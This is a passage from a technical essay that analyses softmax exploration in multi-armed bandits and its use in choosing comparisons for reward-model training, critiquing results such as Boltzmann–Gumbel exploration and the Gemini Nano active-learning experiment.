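The learner needs to know $\Delta$ in advance because a smaller gap takes more samples to detect and then requires a higher learning rate. It needs to know $T$ because committing to the wrong arm loses more reward in a longer game, so the risk of doing so has to be smaller. In practice people rarely know the gap, since the purpose of exploring is to find out which arm is better and by how much.

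The warm-up is also very long. With two arms and a gap of 0.1, it takes about 80,000 rounds if $T$ is 10,000, so the game ends first. The warm-up finishes only if $T$ is above roughly 100,000. In a game of a million rounds, it takes 120,000 rounds and adds about 5,700 to the regret. The printed bound on regret is about 122,000 for that game, which is more than the 100,000 that the learner would lose by pulling the worse arm every time. But the proof bounds the number of pulls of worse arms, and each of those adds only 0.1 to the regret here, so the bound on regret is about 12,200.

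### Which schedules the theorems rule out

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues claim in their abstract that softmax exploration behaves suboptimally with any monotone learning-rate sequence, and they describe Theorem 2's schedule as "nonmonotone". But that schedule stays at 1, jumps up at round $\tau$, and rises afterward. It never decreases, so it is monotone in the ordinary sense. *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) repeats the claim about any monotone schedule.

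The theorems rule out less than this. Proposition 1 excludes learning rates that grow more slowly than $\log t$, and its formula extends this to $c\log t$ with $c$ below $1/\Delta$. The proof of Theorem 1 excludes rates of at least $c\log t$ with $c$ above 2. The theorem itself is stated for any rate above $2\log t$ from the first round. This includes some rates that the proof does not cover, because the chances of returning can have an infinite sum when the rate is only just above $2\log t$. It also omits some rates that the proof does cover. The high rate can begin after any fixed number of rounds, because there is always some small probability that the better arm has paid only zeros until then.

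Theorem 2's schedule avoids this problem because its warm-up gets longer as $T$ grows, which really makes it a different schedule for each horizon. For a single rising schedule used at all horizons, the abstract's claim does seem to hold, although the paper doesn't spell out the argument. If the chances of returning to the better arm in the coin example have a finite sum, regret is linear. If the sum is infinite, the learning rate must be no higher than about $2\log t$ in infinitely many rounds $t$. Since the schedule never decreases, the rate was no higher in any earlier round. By such a round, even with known means, the learner will have drawn the worse arm about $t^{1-2\Delta}$ times, apart from logarithmic factors. With a gap of 0.1, that is $t^{0.8}$, far more than $\log t$.

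Some published results that seem to contradict this failure concern other algorithms. Kuleshov and Precup (2014), in *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems*, mention a 1998 guarantee of near-logarithmic regret for softmax with a falling temperature. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues list the 1998 work among methods that use importance-weighted estimates, which divide each reward by the probability of the pull that produced it, so the estimate for a rarely pulled arm gets a large correction when the learner pulls it. Kuleshov and Precup used fixed temperatures because earlier experiments had found no practical advantage in lowering them.

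*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) analyses a softmax over adjustable parameters instead of average rewards. After each pull, the algorithm moves every parameter by a small gradient step. The step for an unpulled arm is proportional to that arm's probability, so an arm's probability falls more slowly as it shrinks, and no faster than about $1/t$. As with the $2\log t$ schedule, these probabilities sum to infinity, so the learner pulls every arm infinitely often.

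This algorithm also has a tuning problem. In *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, Lattimore (2026) notes that other researchers found a small flaw in an earlier regret proof by Mei and colleagues. He proves a new bound, but it requires a very small step size. For two arms, a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the step size can be at most about 0.00008. Like Theorem 2's schedule, this limit depends on the gap and the horizon.

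### Regret gives way to wasted labels

A team collecting comparisons for a reward model has a different aim from the learner in these theorems, so only part of the result applies to the team.

The part about too much exploration mostly doesn't apply to reward learning. In Proposition 1, every pull of the worse arm counts as a loss, but regret hardly matters with paid raters, and every comparison needs a second response anyway. The rate $\log(t\Delta^2)/\Delta$ is therefore no guide to the right temperature for choosing their comparisons.

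The team can waste labels on poor responses if the temperature is high, or on near-ties if it is low. In the setting of Proposition 1, every further label would be wasted, whichever arms it concerned, because the learner already knows both means.

A team usually knows its label budget, which plays the role of $T$. But there is no single $\Delta$, because the gap between the best responses differs from prompt to prompt and is often close to zero. The team also may not control the schedule, because the effective learning rate changes with the scale of the reward model's scores.

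### Locking on to the wrong responses

The danger of committing too early does carry over. Suppose each prompt has 100 candidates, of which 99 have the same score and one is a table that the model scores a point lower. Passive sampling would include the table in about 1,000 of 50,000 comparisons. Softmax selection at a temperature of 0.5 would include it in about 137. At a temperature of 0.1, the table would have less than a 5% chance of appearing even once in the 50,000 comparisons, as long as the model's scores don't change.

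An unlucky start is also quite possible, because raters disagree often enough that a few early labels on tables can be misleading.

Wrong scores are harder to correct with comparisons than with direct rewards, because a comparison depends only on the difference between two scores. In the earlier example, the model scores A at 2.0, B at 1.8 and C at 1.0. Suppose the true scores are 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 1.0 for C. A bandit learner that pulled A would receive about 0.5 on average, so its estimate for A would fall below its estimate for C, and it would switch. A rater who compares A with B prefers A 55% of the time, as the model predicts. The model already has the difference of 0.2 right, so more labels on this pair cannot show that both responses are worse than C.

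Having many candidates may make this failure less serious. Overman and Bayati study softmax exploration with a rising learning rate on many arms whose means are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In simulations of 50,000 rounds with 20 arms, softmax had an average regret of 604, compared with 102 for Thompson sampling, which tracks uncertainty. With 100 arms, softmax did about as well as Thompson sampling. If many arms are nearly as good as the best, the learner loses little by abandoning a few of them.

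A hundred responses from one language model may well include many good ones. However, the arms in this study are independent, while a reward model can make the same mistake about every answer written as a table. If it scores them all too low, softmax exploration would stop choosing any of them, and the loss would depend on how good the best prose answers are.

### Whether generalisation can rescue an abandoned response

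A reward model, unlike a bandit learner with separate arms, can change its score for a response that no rater has seen. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) show when this kind of generalisation is enough for greedy choice to succeed. Their learner knows which reward functions are possible and always acts on the one that best fits its data.

A decoy is a false reward function that ranks a suboptimal arm highest but is right about that arm's mean reward. A learner that believes a decoy keeps pulling that arm and sees exactly the rewards it expects. In the coin example, a decoy is the belief that the arms have mean rewards of 0 and 0.5. A learner that knew the two means add up to 1.1 could not hold this belief, because a mean of 0.5 for one arm would imply 0.6 for the other. Slivkins and colleagues prove that greedy choice has at most logarithmic regret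 if there are no decoys. If there is one, greedy choice has a positive, though possibly very small, probability of getting stuck on it forever.

Decoys exist for almost all the standard bandit problems examined, including those where reward is a weighted sum of an arm's features. Decoys can be ruled out when the learner also receives a context, as a reward model receives a prompt. If the contexts vary enough, the arms the learner picks will together show every combination of features needed to determine all the weights, so no decoys exist. This requires a model that can generalise far from its data. If the learner may assume only that similar options have similar rewards, decoys are again typical.

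Varied contexts do not help if only the abandoned arm has a particular feature. Slivkins and colleagues construct a case in which the feature's true weight is 1 and the decoy reward function gives it a weight of −1. The two functions assign the same reward to every arm without the feature, and a policy that is optimal under the decoy never chooses the arm that has it.

Tables could be in the same position. Labels on prose can teach a reward model a lot about accuracy and relevance, which also matter in tables, but little about whether raters like tables. If the model's penalty for tables is moderate, then across thousands of different prompts some tables will have content good enough to be selected anyway, and their labels can correct the penalty. If the penalty is larger than any plausible difference in content, tables won't be selected at a low temperature, and the penalty won't be corrected.

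Applying this to preference data is an inference, since the theorems concern greedy choice and observed rewards. Softmax selection is safer than greedy choice because it never gives a candidate zero probability. Comparisons are riskier than observed rewards because a decoy only has to get the difference in reward between the displayed responses right. Dwaracherla and colleagues observed a case in which a reward model trained with softmax selection failed to recover from an early mistake.

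## Repairs that add uncertainty to softmax exploration

Softmax exploration can abandon a good option after a few unlucky draws because the randomness in its choices doesn't depend on how much evidence supports each estimate. The Gumbel trick shows where that randomness enters, and therefore where it could be modified to fix the problem.

### The same noise for every option

Softmax sampling is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise $G_i$ to each $r_i/\tau$ and choosing the option with the largest sum. That option also has the smallest value of $e^{-G_i}/e^{r_i/\tau}$. Because $e^{-G_i}$ has an exponential distribution with a mean of one, this value is a random waiting time with rate $e^{r_i/\tau}$. The probability that option $i$ has the shortest waiting time is its share of the total rate, $e^{r_i/\tau}/\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}$, which is the softmax formula.

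An option with 400 draws therefore gets noise from the same distribution as an option with four. But the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so the average of four draws is typically ten times as far from the true mean as the average of 400.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues correct this by shrinking each option's noise at the same rate. Their algorithm, Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration, chooses

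$$I_{t+1} = \arg\max_i \left\{ \hat{\mu}_{t,i} + \frac{C}{\sqrt{N_{t,i}}}\, Z_{t,i} \right\},$$

where $N_{t,i}$ counts the draws of arm $i$ so far and $Z_{t,i}$ is fresh Gumbel noise. The constant $C$ should match the noise in a single reward. For rewards of 0 or 1, they recommend $C = 1/2$.

Suppose arm A has averaged 0.6 over 400 draws and arm B has averaged 0.4. If B has only four draws, its noise has a scale of 0.25, while A's has a scale of 0.025. B then wins about 35% of the time. If B also has 400 draws, it wins about once in 3,000 rounds. Ordinary softmax exploration at a temperature of 0.1 chooses B 12% of the time in both cases. (Standard Gumbel noise averages 0.58, not zero, so an arm with few draws also gets a small bonus here. In ordinary softmax exploration every arm gets the same bonus, which cancels.)

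The algorithm also avoids getting stuck on the worse arm in the two-armed example, where the better arm returns 0 on its first draw and the other arm always returns 1/2. After that first draw, the better arm's noise scale stays at 0.5 until the learner draws it again. Once the learner has drawn the other arm many times, it chooses the better arm whenever that arm's Gumbel number exceeds 1, which happens in 31% of rounds. If the better arm's first nine draws all returned 0, the chance would still be 5% per round, and it would stay there until the learner drew the arm again.

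### What the guarantee costs

Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration needs neither the gap nor the number of rounds in advance. If $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards and $C=\sigma$, its regret is of order

$$\sum_{i:\,\Delta_i>0} \frac{\sigma^2 \log^2(T\Delta_i^2/\sigma^2)}{\Delta_i}.$$

Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration is usually compared with UCB (upper confidence bound), an algorithm that always pulls the arm with the highest sum of average reward and a bonus for having few draws. UCB's regret grows like $\log T/\Delta_i$ for each worse arm, so the regret of Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration is larger by a factor of $\log T$.

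The extra factor arises because the Gumbel distribution's right tail decays only exponentially. After $N$ draws of a worse arm, the chance that its noise exceeds the gap $\Delta$ is roughly $e^{-\Delta\sqrt{N}/C}$. This chance falls to $1/T$ only when $N$ reaches $C^2\log^2 T/\Delta^2$, and each of those draws adds $\Delta$ to the regret.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove a bound of $200\,\sigma\sqrt{KT}\log K$ for $K$ arms and $T$ rounds in the worst case over all possible gaps, and they show that the factor $\log K$ cannot be removed. UCB's worst-case bound is of order $\sqrt{KT\log T}$. They call their bound an improvement on UCB's, which is right for a fixed number of arms and enough rounds. In a million rounds, $\sqrt{\log T}$ is 3.7, so if one ignores the constants, the improvement holds up to about 40 arms. But the constants are not small, and with ten arms, a million rounds and $\sigma=1/2$,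 their bound is about 728,000.

If $C$ is set too low, the guarantee still holds but is weaker. One term of the bound contains the factor $e^{\sigma^2/2C^2}$, which is 1.6 when $C = \sigma$, 7.4 when $C = \sigma/2$, and about 3,000 when $C = \sigma/4$.

A later repair gets rid of the extra logarithm. Bian and Jun (2021), in *Maillard Sampling*, revive a rule from Odalric-Ambrym Maillard's 2013 doctoral thesis:

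$$p_{t,i} \propto \exp\left(-\frac{N_{t-1,i}\,\hat{\Delta}_{t-1,i}^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $\hat{\Delta}$ is the gap between an arm's average and the highest average. Squaring the gap makes the tail fall off like that of a normal distribution, so about $\log T/\Delta^2$ draws of a worse arm are enough. In the example above, this rule chooses B 42% of the time after four draws and practically never after 400. Bian and Jun prove that its regret is asymptotically optimal and recommend it as a replacement for Boltzmann exploration. The rule also gives each arm's probability in a simple formula, which Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration does not. Analysts need these probabilities to estimate from old data how a different rule would have performed.

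### Ten arms and 5,000 zeros

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues compared their algorithm, Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration, with UCB and three versions of softmax exploration on ten arms over a million rounds. Nine arms gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and the best arm did so with probability 0.51. The softmax versions used a constant temperature, one falling like $1/\log t$, and one falling like $1/\sqrt{t}$. They ran every algorithm with a range of values for $C$.

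When the rewards were left unaltered, some of the softmax versions did reasonably well if their settings happened to suit the problem. The researchers then set the best arm's first 5,000 rewards to 0. All three softmax versions failed to identify the best arm, while Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration and UCB still performed well. Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration did slightly better than UCB, and did notably well at the recommended $C$.

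The 5,000 zeros are presumably the rewards the arm would have given in each of the first 5,000 rounds, not rewards observed from 5,000 draws. After observing 200 zeros from the arm, Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration with $C=1/2$ would draw it less than once in a million rounds, so it could not have recovered after observing 5,000.

This was a stress test, so it doesn't show how often softmax exploration fails in ordinary use. The chance of even ten zeros in a row from the best arm is less than one in a thousand. The stakes were also low, because a learner that never found the best arm would lose at most 10,000 of a possible 510,000 over the whole game.

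### Forced exploration instead of counts

*Almost Boltzmann Exploration* (Gupta, Kong and colleagues, 2019) keeps the softmax formula but adds periodic forced draws of every arm. In cycle $i$, the algorithm pulls each arm $\lfloor c\,i^{\alpha} \rfloor$ times, then runs softmax exploration for $K \cdot 2^i$ rounds. Forced draws soon become rare because the softmax phases double in length. With ten arms ($K = 10$) and $c = \alpha = 1$, a million rounds include 136 forced draws of each arm, or 1,360 in total, which is about 0.14% of all rounds.

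For a fixed problem, regret grows like $K\log^{1+\alpha}T$. Any $\alpha$ below 1 therefore beats the $\log^2 T$ of Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration, at least on paper. But the bound also contains a term that doesn't depend on $T$ and includes the factor $2^{\gamma}$, with

$$\gamma = \left(\frac{32\,(\alpha+1)\ln 2}{c\,\Delta^2}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

For a gap of 0.1 with $c=\alpha=1$, $\gamma$ is about 4,436, so the factor has more than 1,300 digits. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.5 raises $\gamma$ to about 11 million. A larger $c$ helps, but choosing it well requires knowing the gap. The algorithm seems to perform much better than its bound guarantees. Gupta and colleagues found that very little forced exploration was enough in experiments that used bandits to speed up the training of image and letter classifiers.

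Forced exploration is wasteful because arms the learner already knows are poor get as many forced draws as the others. But it is easy to apply to comparisons. A team that uses softmax selection could choose the pair at random for 5% of its prompts. In the earlier example of one underrated table among 100 candidates, this would put the table in about 50 of 50,000 comparisons, even at a temperature so low that softmax alone would probably never show it.

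### A softmax that corrects itself

The gradient bandit algorithm that Mei and colleagues analyse keeps returning to neglected arms, as noted earlier, although it uses neither counts nor forced draws. The reason lies in its update rule. When arm $a$ pays $R$, the algorithm sets

$$\theta_a \leftarrow \theta_a + \eta\,(1-\pi_a)\,R, \qquad \theta_b \leftarrow \theta_b - \eta\,\pi_b\,R \quad \text{for every other arm } b,$$

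where $\pi$ is the softmax of the parameters $\theta$ and $\eta$ is the step size. If an arm already has a probability of 0.99, a reward of 1/2 raises its parameter by only $0.005\,\eta$. The learner commits more slowly the further it has committed. In ordinary softmax exploration with a rising learning rate, the schedule keeps sharpening the probabilities even if no new evidence comes in about the neglected arm.

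*Small steps no more* (2025), by Mei and colleagues, proves that the algorithm converges for any constant step size if no two arms have the same mean, but convergence can be extremely slow. While the learner is stuck on the worse arm in the two-armed example, the expected number of returns to the better one grows only like $\log t/\eta$. With a step size of 10, each further expected return takes about 22,000 times as many rounds as the one before. Lattimore cites a lower bound showing that regret in the continuous-time version can grow linearly even over long horizons if the step size is too large a multiple of the squared gap. Starting with a low probability on the best arm also slows learning. In ten-arm simulations by Mei and colleagues, the algorithm stayed on a long plateau when that probability started at 2% or 3%.

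Softmax selection for comparisons can't use this mechanism, because its scores come from a reward model fitted to labels, not from steps of this kind.

### Responses without draw counts

The count-based repairs have a simpler problem. A newly generated response has never been compared, so $N$ is zero for every candidate and $C/\sqrt{N}$ is infinite. If a team counted each response as having one draw, all the candidates would get noise of the same scale and the rule would become ordinary softmax selection.

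Even if responses did recur, counting each response's comparisons would not be enough. If raters compared A with B 400 times, both would have high counts, but those labels couldn't show whether either is better than C.

One substitute is to count similar responses. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) trains a small network to estimate a pseudo-count, a measure of how often similar prompt-response pairs have already appeared. The network's input is a language model's last hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the text. The language model stays fixed, so the extra computation is small. Whether this helps depends on which texts have similar hidden states. If the hidden state mainly represents the topic, a table about tax might get a high pseudo-count because of earlier prose about tax.

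Disagreement among models can also replace counts. Sukhija and colleagues add a term to the softmax exponent for how much the learner would learn from an action, which they estimate from the disagreement in an ensemble. For a single predicted quantity, this term multiplies an option's weight by $1 + s^2/\sigma^2$, where $s$ is the model's standard error and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. For the four candidates in the earlier example, with a noise variance of 1, it multiplies C's weight by 3.25 and the others' by 1.01. At a temperature of 0.5, C's probability on the first draw rises from 7% to about 21%.

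The trouble with softmax exploration comes mostly from the scores it uses, rather than from sampling at random. *B3O* (2026), a paper on choosing experiments in batches, supports this with a proof. It applies softmax to UCB scores, which already include a bonus for uncertainty. Sampling this way adds only negligible regret compared with always taking the highest score, as long as the inverse temperature rises somewhat faster than $\sqrt{t}$.

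### Mixing a softmax rival with an uncertain one

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, combine softmax selection with a rule that favors high uncertainty. They estimate the uncertainty from a single reward model, using the Laplace approximation instead of an ensemble.

This method trains the model as usual and then looks at how quickly the loss rises as the parameters $\theta$ move away from their trained values $\hat{\theta}$:

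$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) \approx \mathcal{L}(\hat{\theta}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\hat{\theta})^{\top} H\,(\theta-\hat{\theta}).$$

The approximation treats the parameters as normally distributed around $\hat{\theta}$ with covariance $H^{-1}$, where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The more steeply the loss rises in some direction away from $\hat{\theta}$, the smaller the variance in that direction, because fewer values fit the data almost as well as $\hat{\theta}$.

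For a model with 70 million parameters, $H$ would have about 4.9 quadrillion entries. Cercola and colleagues compute it only for the last layer, which turns the features of a response into a score. That layer has about 512 parameters, so $H$ has roughly 262,000 entries.

With a linear last layer, the result closely resembles the $C/\sqrt{N}$ rule. Suppose one feature is 1 for tables and 0 for prose. Each label comparing a table with an evenly matched prose answer adds $p(1-p) = 0.25$ to the precision of the feature's weight, as in the Fisher information. If the responses differ in no other feature and we ignore the penalty on large weights, four such labels give a standard error of 1, and 400 give 0.1. The same uncertainty applies to every new table, even though no rater has seen it. Comparing two tables adds no precision to this weight, because the feature is the same for both.

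The approximation's weakness is that it treats the features as fixed. In Cercola and colleagues' language-model experiment, the estimate therefore leaves out uncertainty about nearly all of the roughly six million trained parameters.

For each prompt, their method draws one plausible set of last-layer parameters and takes the response with the highest score under that draw, as double Thompson sampling does. It then looks for a rival in one of two ways. "Sparring" draws the rival from a softmax over predicted scores, while "MaxVar" picks the rival whose chance of losing to the first response is most uncertain. A mixing weight $\alpha$ combines the two scores after standardising each to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one:

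$$J_\alpha = \alpha\, \tilde{S}_{\text{spar}} + (1-\alpha)\, \tilde{S}_{\text{var}}.$$

In the earlier example with four candidates, let A be the first response, the temperature be 0.5, and the sparring score be the softmax probability. B then has the highest sparring score and C by far the highest variance. If the rival is the candidate with the highest combined score, C is chosen at $\alpha = 0.5$ and B once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.53, so in this case the mixture switches quite abruptly from favoring variance to favoring the sparring score.

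The first experiment tested the method on a numerical problem rather than on language. The program searched for the lowest point of the Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem with a long curved valley, by asking which of two points was better. In two dimensions and with $\alpha = 0.5$, the method's final error was 44% lower on average than that of the older preferential Bayesian optimization. In ten dimensions, the older method ran out of memory after 650 queries, while the new one completed all 4,000. These results mostly reflect the use of a neural network in place of a Gaussian process, a statistical model that requires computation proportional to the cube of the number of queries. The more relevant test varied $\alpha$ over 38 runs in two dimensions, and $\alpha = 0.5$ needed the fewest queries.

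In the second experiment, Pythia-70M, a very small language model, generated responses to prompts from a public dialogue dataset. A separate reward model, PairRM, stood in for the human rater. The baseline compared two randomly sampled responses. The table gives the accuracy of the trained reward model on held-out preferences.

| Rule for the rival | 1,400 labels, mean and standard deviation of three runs | 3,500 labels, one run |
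|---|---|---|
| $\alpha=0$ (MaxVar only) | 59.6% ± 0.1 | 58.7% |
| $\alpha=0.2$ | 58.5% ± 0.8 | 58.9% |
| $\alpha=0.5$ | 59.7% ± 1.4 | 61.6% |
| $\alpha=0.8$ | 57.7% ± 2.6 | 61.5% |
| $\alpha=1$ (sparring only) | 59.3% ± 0.1 | 63.5% |
| Random pairs | 56.1% ± 2.2 | 54.9% |

All the active versions beat random pairs, by up to 3.6 points with the smaller budget and 8.6 with the larger. The differences between values of $\alpha$ are much less convincing. With 500 test comparisons, each run's accuracy has a standard error of about two points from chance alone. With 1,400 labels, the two pure rules and the even mixture are within half a point of each other.

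Cercola and colleagues suggest that $\alpha=1$ did best with more labels because the reward model had become less uncertain, so exploration helped less. That is plausible, but it rests on a single run. In that run, random pairs and MaxVar both did slightly worse with 3,500 labels than with 1,400, which suggests that much of the ordering is due to noise.

With $\alpha=1$, the first response still comes from a random draw of plausible parameters, so that result is also not a success for plain softmax selection. The experiment has no condition in which a softmax over point estimates picks both responses, so it can't show how much the added uncertainty improves on softmax selection. Cercola and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly measured reward-model accuracy with a proxy rater, and leave tests with human raters and the final policy to future work.

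## The 2024 Gemini Nano experiment: softmax against two uncertainty-driven rules

In July 2024, Dwaracherla and colleagues presented the comparison that Cercola and colleagues' experiment lacks at ICML, a major machine learning conference. They compared passive sampling, infomax, double Thompson sampling and plain softmax selection, which used a point estimate to choose both responses. Double Thompson sampling did best and passive sampling did worst. The experiment tests softmax selection for reward learning more directly than any of the bandit results do.

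### How the experiment worked

Each batch had 32 prompts drawn at random from the training part of Anthropic's public helpfulness dataset. For each prompt, Gemini Nano, the smallest model in Google's first Gemini family, generated 100 candidate responses. The selection rule picked two, and a simulated rater chose between them. The 32 new comparisons went into a buffer that kept the most recent 3,200, or 100 batches. The reward model then trained on random samples from the buffer before the next batch.

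Softmax selection used a single small network, with two hidden layers of 128 units, as its reward model. Infomax and double Thompson sampling used an ensemble of ten such networks. Every network took Gemini Nano's last hidden state, or embedding, as input, and Gemini Nano's own weights stayed fixed. Dwaracherla and colleagues added a penalty that pulled each of the ten networks towards its own random starting weights, to keep them from converging on the same answer.

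The simulated rater was a reward model built from Gemini Pro, a much larger model, and trained on Anthropic's human preference data. It turned its two scores into a Bradley–Terry probability and drew the label at random. On held-out human comparisons, it agreed with the human choice 75.5% of the time for helpfulness and 74.8% for harmlessness. This is better than it sounds. The simulator's labels typically split about three to one, so even people who chose exactly as it does would side with its favourite only about 75% of the time at most. (The two figures come from different sets of comparisons, so this check is rough.)

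To evaluate a trained reward model, the researchers had Gemini Nano write 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts. The reward model picked the response it scored highest, and the simulated rater compared that response with an ordinary one from Gemini Nano. The win rate is the average probability that the rater prefers the picked response. A reward model that scored responses at random would get about 50%.

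The researchers averaged the simulator's probabilities instead of drawing labels from them, which reduces noise. If the probabilities vary about as much as they did during training, 2,048 prompts give a standard error of roughly 0.5 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for drawn labels. They also averaged each result over five runs with different random seeds.

Picking the best of 100 responses stands in for fine-tuning the language model. It needs much less computation, and the results don't depend on how well someone chose the fine-tuning settings. But the win rate depends only on the response with the top score, and this suits double Thompson sampling better than infomax. A test of accuracy on random pairs might have ranked the two differently.

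The researchers tuned the weight penalty and the number of training steps per batch for each of the four methods, and also tuned the temperature for softmax selection. More training steps helped infomax but eventually made the other methods overfit.

### Ten times fewer labels than passive sampling

All three active rules reached higher win rates than passive sampling with the same number of labels. Infomax did very well in the early batches but later fell far short of double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax was still using labels to gain information that didn't help find good responses. Early in training, almost any informative label improves the reward model, but later much of the remaining disagreement may concern responses that no version of the model would pick.

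Double Thompson sampling needed about 3,000 labels to reach the win rate that passive sampling reached with 30,000. Lambert estimates that a human label costs $1 to $10, so this would save between $27,000 and $270,000.

The paper plots the number of labels each rule needed and calls the improvement from uncertainty estimates "dramatic", but the text doesn't give the ratio of labels needed by double Thompson sampling to those needed by softmax selection. The tenfold saving is relative to passive sampling, so it is wrong to quote it as the benefit of replacing softmax selection.

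The buffer may also have inflated the tenfold figure. After 3,000 labels, double Thompson sampling had not yet filled its buffer, so its reward model was still training on every label. After 30,000 labels, passive sampling had discarded 26,800. Those labels still had some influence because the network kept the weights it had learned from them. With ten training steps per batch, for example, the network would train on each comparison about ten times before discarding it. But a team with 30,000 labels would normally train on all of them at the end, and passive sampling might then do better. The paper reports no run with a larger buffer.

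All four curves appear to level off. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's limited capacity, which is roughly the number of parameters it learns from feedback. But in a related test, they widened the single network from 128 units per layer to as many as 2,048, and it did not improve substantially. The leveling off might instead come from the fixed embedding, which may not contain everything the simulated rater responds to, or from the buffer.

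They also argue that the percentage saving grows with the amount of feedback, and that efficient exploration could reduce the number of labels needed by several orders of magnitude once there are billions of interactions. They base this on the shape of curves that show how many labels another rule needs (vertical axis) to match the win rate that double Thompson sampling reaches with a given number of labels (horizontal axis). They describe the curves as concave, although they say that the plots are not conclusive.

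With those axes, a concave curve through the origin would mean that the advantage shrinks as labels increase. Suppose a rule needs 15,000 labels to match double Thompson sampling with 1,000, and 30,000 to match it with 3,000. The curve is concave, and the ratio falls from 15 to 10. The ratio would grow only if the curve were convex, so either the axes or the curvature must be described backwards. The runs used only tens of thousands of labels, so they provide very little evidence about billions.

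### The best softmax was close to greedy

Dwaracherla and colleagues tested softmax selection at temperatures of 0, 0.0001, 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The formula is undefined at zero, so that setting presumably means the rater always sees the top two responses. Small temperatures gave the best results, and very large ones performed about as well as passive sampling, as expected from the formula.

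How greedy a small temperature is depends on the spread of the scores, which the paper doesn't report. The simulated rater's three-to-one splits correspond to a typical gap of about one point between two responses, so the scores of a well-fitted reward model should have a standard deviation not far from 1. If 100 scores are spaced like typical draws from a normal distribution with that standard deviation, the top two responses make up these shares of pairs:

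| Temperature | Pairs that contain the top two |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | nearly 100% |
| 0.1 | 85% |
| 1 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 0.03% |
| Passive sampling | 0.02% |

The best version of softmax selection was therefore probably close to greedy selection, with little of the randomness meant to make it explore. But the researchers tried no temperature between 0.1 and 1, the range where nearly all of the change from greedy to broad selection happens in this calculation. A temperature of 0.3 might have done better than any they tested.

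The greedy variant, which always shows the top-scoring response, did about as well at its best temperature as ordinary softmax selection. Together, the two temperature sweeps covered showing the top two responses, the top response and a random one, and two random ones. Pairing the point estimate's top response with a randomly chosen opponent did not improve on the best softmax selection.

Nearly greedy selection beat passive sampling, even though greedy choice can do badly in a bandit. The evaluation uses only the top-scoring response of 100, which a random pair includes just 2% of the time. Nearly greedy selection includes it in every comparison, so raters keep testing the responses that the reward model would return. Each new prompt also brings 100 new candidates, so there are more chances to find the model's mistakes than in a two-armed bandit.

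Double Thompson sampling also concentrates on promising responses. With ten networks, it can show at most ten of the 100 candidates, apart from its random fallback. It differs from softmax selection mainly because it can show a response that only one of the ten networks ranks first, while softmax selection uses a single reward estimate.

### One prompt on which softmax selection stayed wrong

To illustrate the difference, Dwaracherla and colleagues followed a single prompt through training. They compared the responses reached with two reward models, one trained with double Thompson sampling and the other with softmax selection. The simulated rater prefers the double Thompson sampling response 57.5% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 0.3 points.

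They then plotted how each model's prediction for this pair changed over 40,000 labels. The model trained with double Thompson sampling sometimes favoured the wrong response but ended up favouring the right one. The model trained with softmax selection also favoured the wrong response and did not recover. Throughout training, the upper end of the ensemble's confidence interval, two standard deviations above its prediction, stayed above 50%, so the interval always included the possibility that the better response would be preferred. The researchers credit the ensemble's recovery to resolving this uncertainty.

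This explanation has a gap, because the prompt comes from the evaluation set and raters labelled only prompts from the training set. Uncertainty about these two responses therefore can't have led any rule to select them for labelling. Labels on response pairs from other prompts must have corrected the model. Double Thompson sampling may well have selected those pairs because the networks' predictions differed on similar responses, but the plot doesn't show that.

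The way the researchers chose the pair also determines how the plot ends. If both models picked from the same candidates, each must score its own pick at least as high as the other's. On any prompt where the two models disagree, the double Thompson sampling prediction must then end above 50% and the softmax prediction below it. The plot shows only that the simulated rater preferred the double Thompson sampling pick. On a prompt where the rater preferred the softmax pick, the same plot would show double Thompson sampling failing to recover.

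Double Thompson sampling has the higher win rate, so prompts that favour it probably outnumber those that favour softmax selection, or involve larger gaps. The paper doesn't give the count. The pair is also so close to a tie that a team would need to label it about 175 times to distinguish 57.5% from 50% at two standard errors. The example illustrates recovery from an error, but only the win rates over all 2,048 prompts can show that recovery is more common with one rule than another.

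### Was the ensemble just a better predictor?

The softmax runs also used a different reward model from the double Thompson sampling runs, a single network instead of an ensemble of ten. An average of ten networks often predicts better than one network, because some of their errors cancel. If this accounted for the whole improvement, a team could get the same gain by averaging an ensemble's scores and keeping softmax selection.

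Averaging could also help in the evaluation. When a single network picks the best of 100 responses, the winner is often one it happens to overrate. Ten networks are less likely to all overrate the same response by chance. The paper doesn't specify how the ten scores were combined, but averaging them is the obvious choice.

Dwaracherla and colleagues use marginal and joint log-loss to compare the predictions of a single network and an ensemble, each trained on 40,000 labels.

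Marginal log-loss is the cross-entropy loss from training, applied to new comparisons one at a time. The single network and the ensemble had similar marginal losses.

Joint log-loss measures how much probability a model gives to a whole set of labels at once. For an ensemble of $S$ networks and ten labels, it is

$$-\log\left(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\prod_{i=1}^{10}P_s(c_i)\right),$$

where $P_s(c_i)$ is the probability that network $s$ gives to label $c_i$. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) uses the same estimate for other kinds of models. The order of operations matters here. The formula multiplies each network's ten probabilities together before averaging over the networks, so a network that is right about all ten labels contributes a lot even if the others are wrong.

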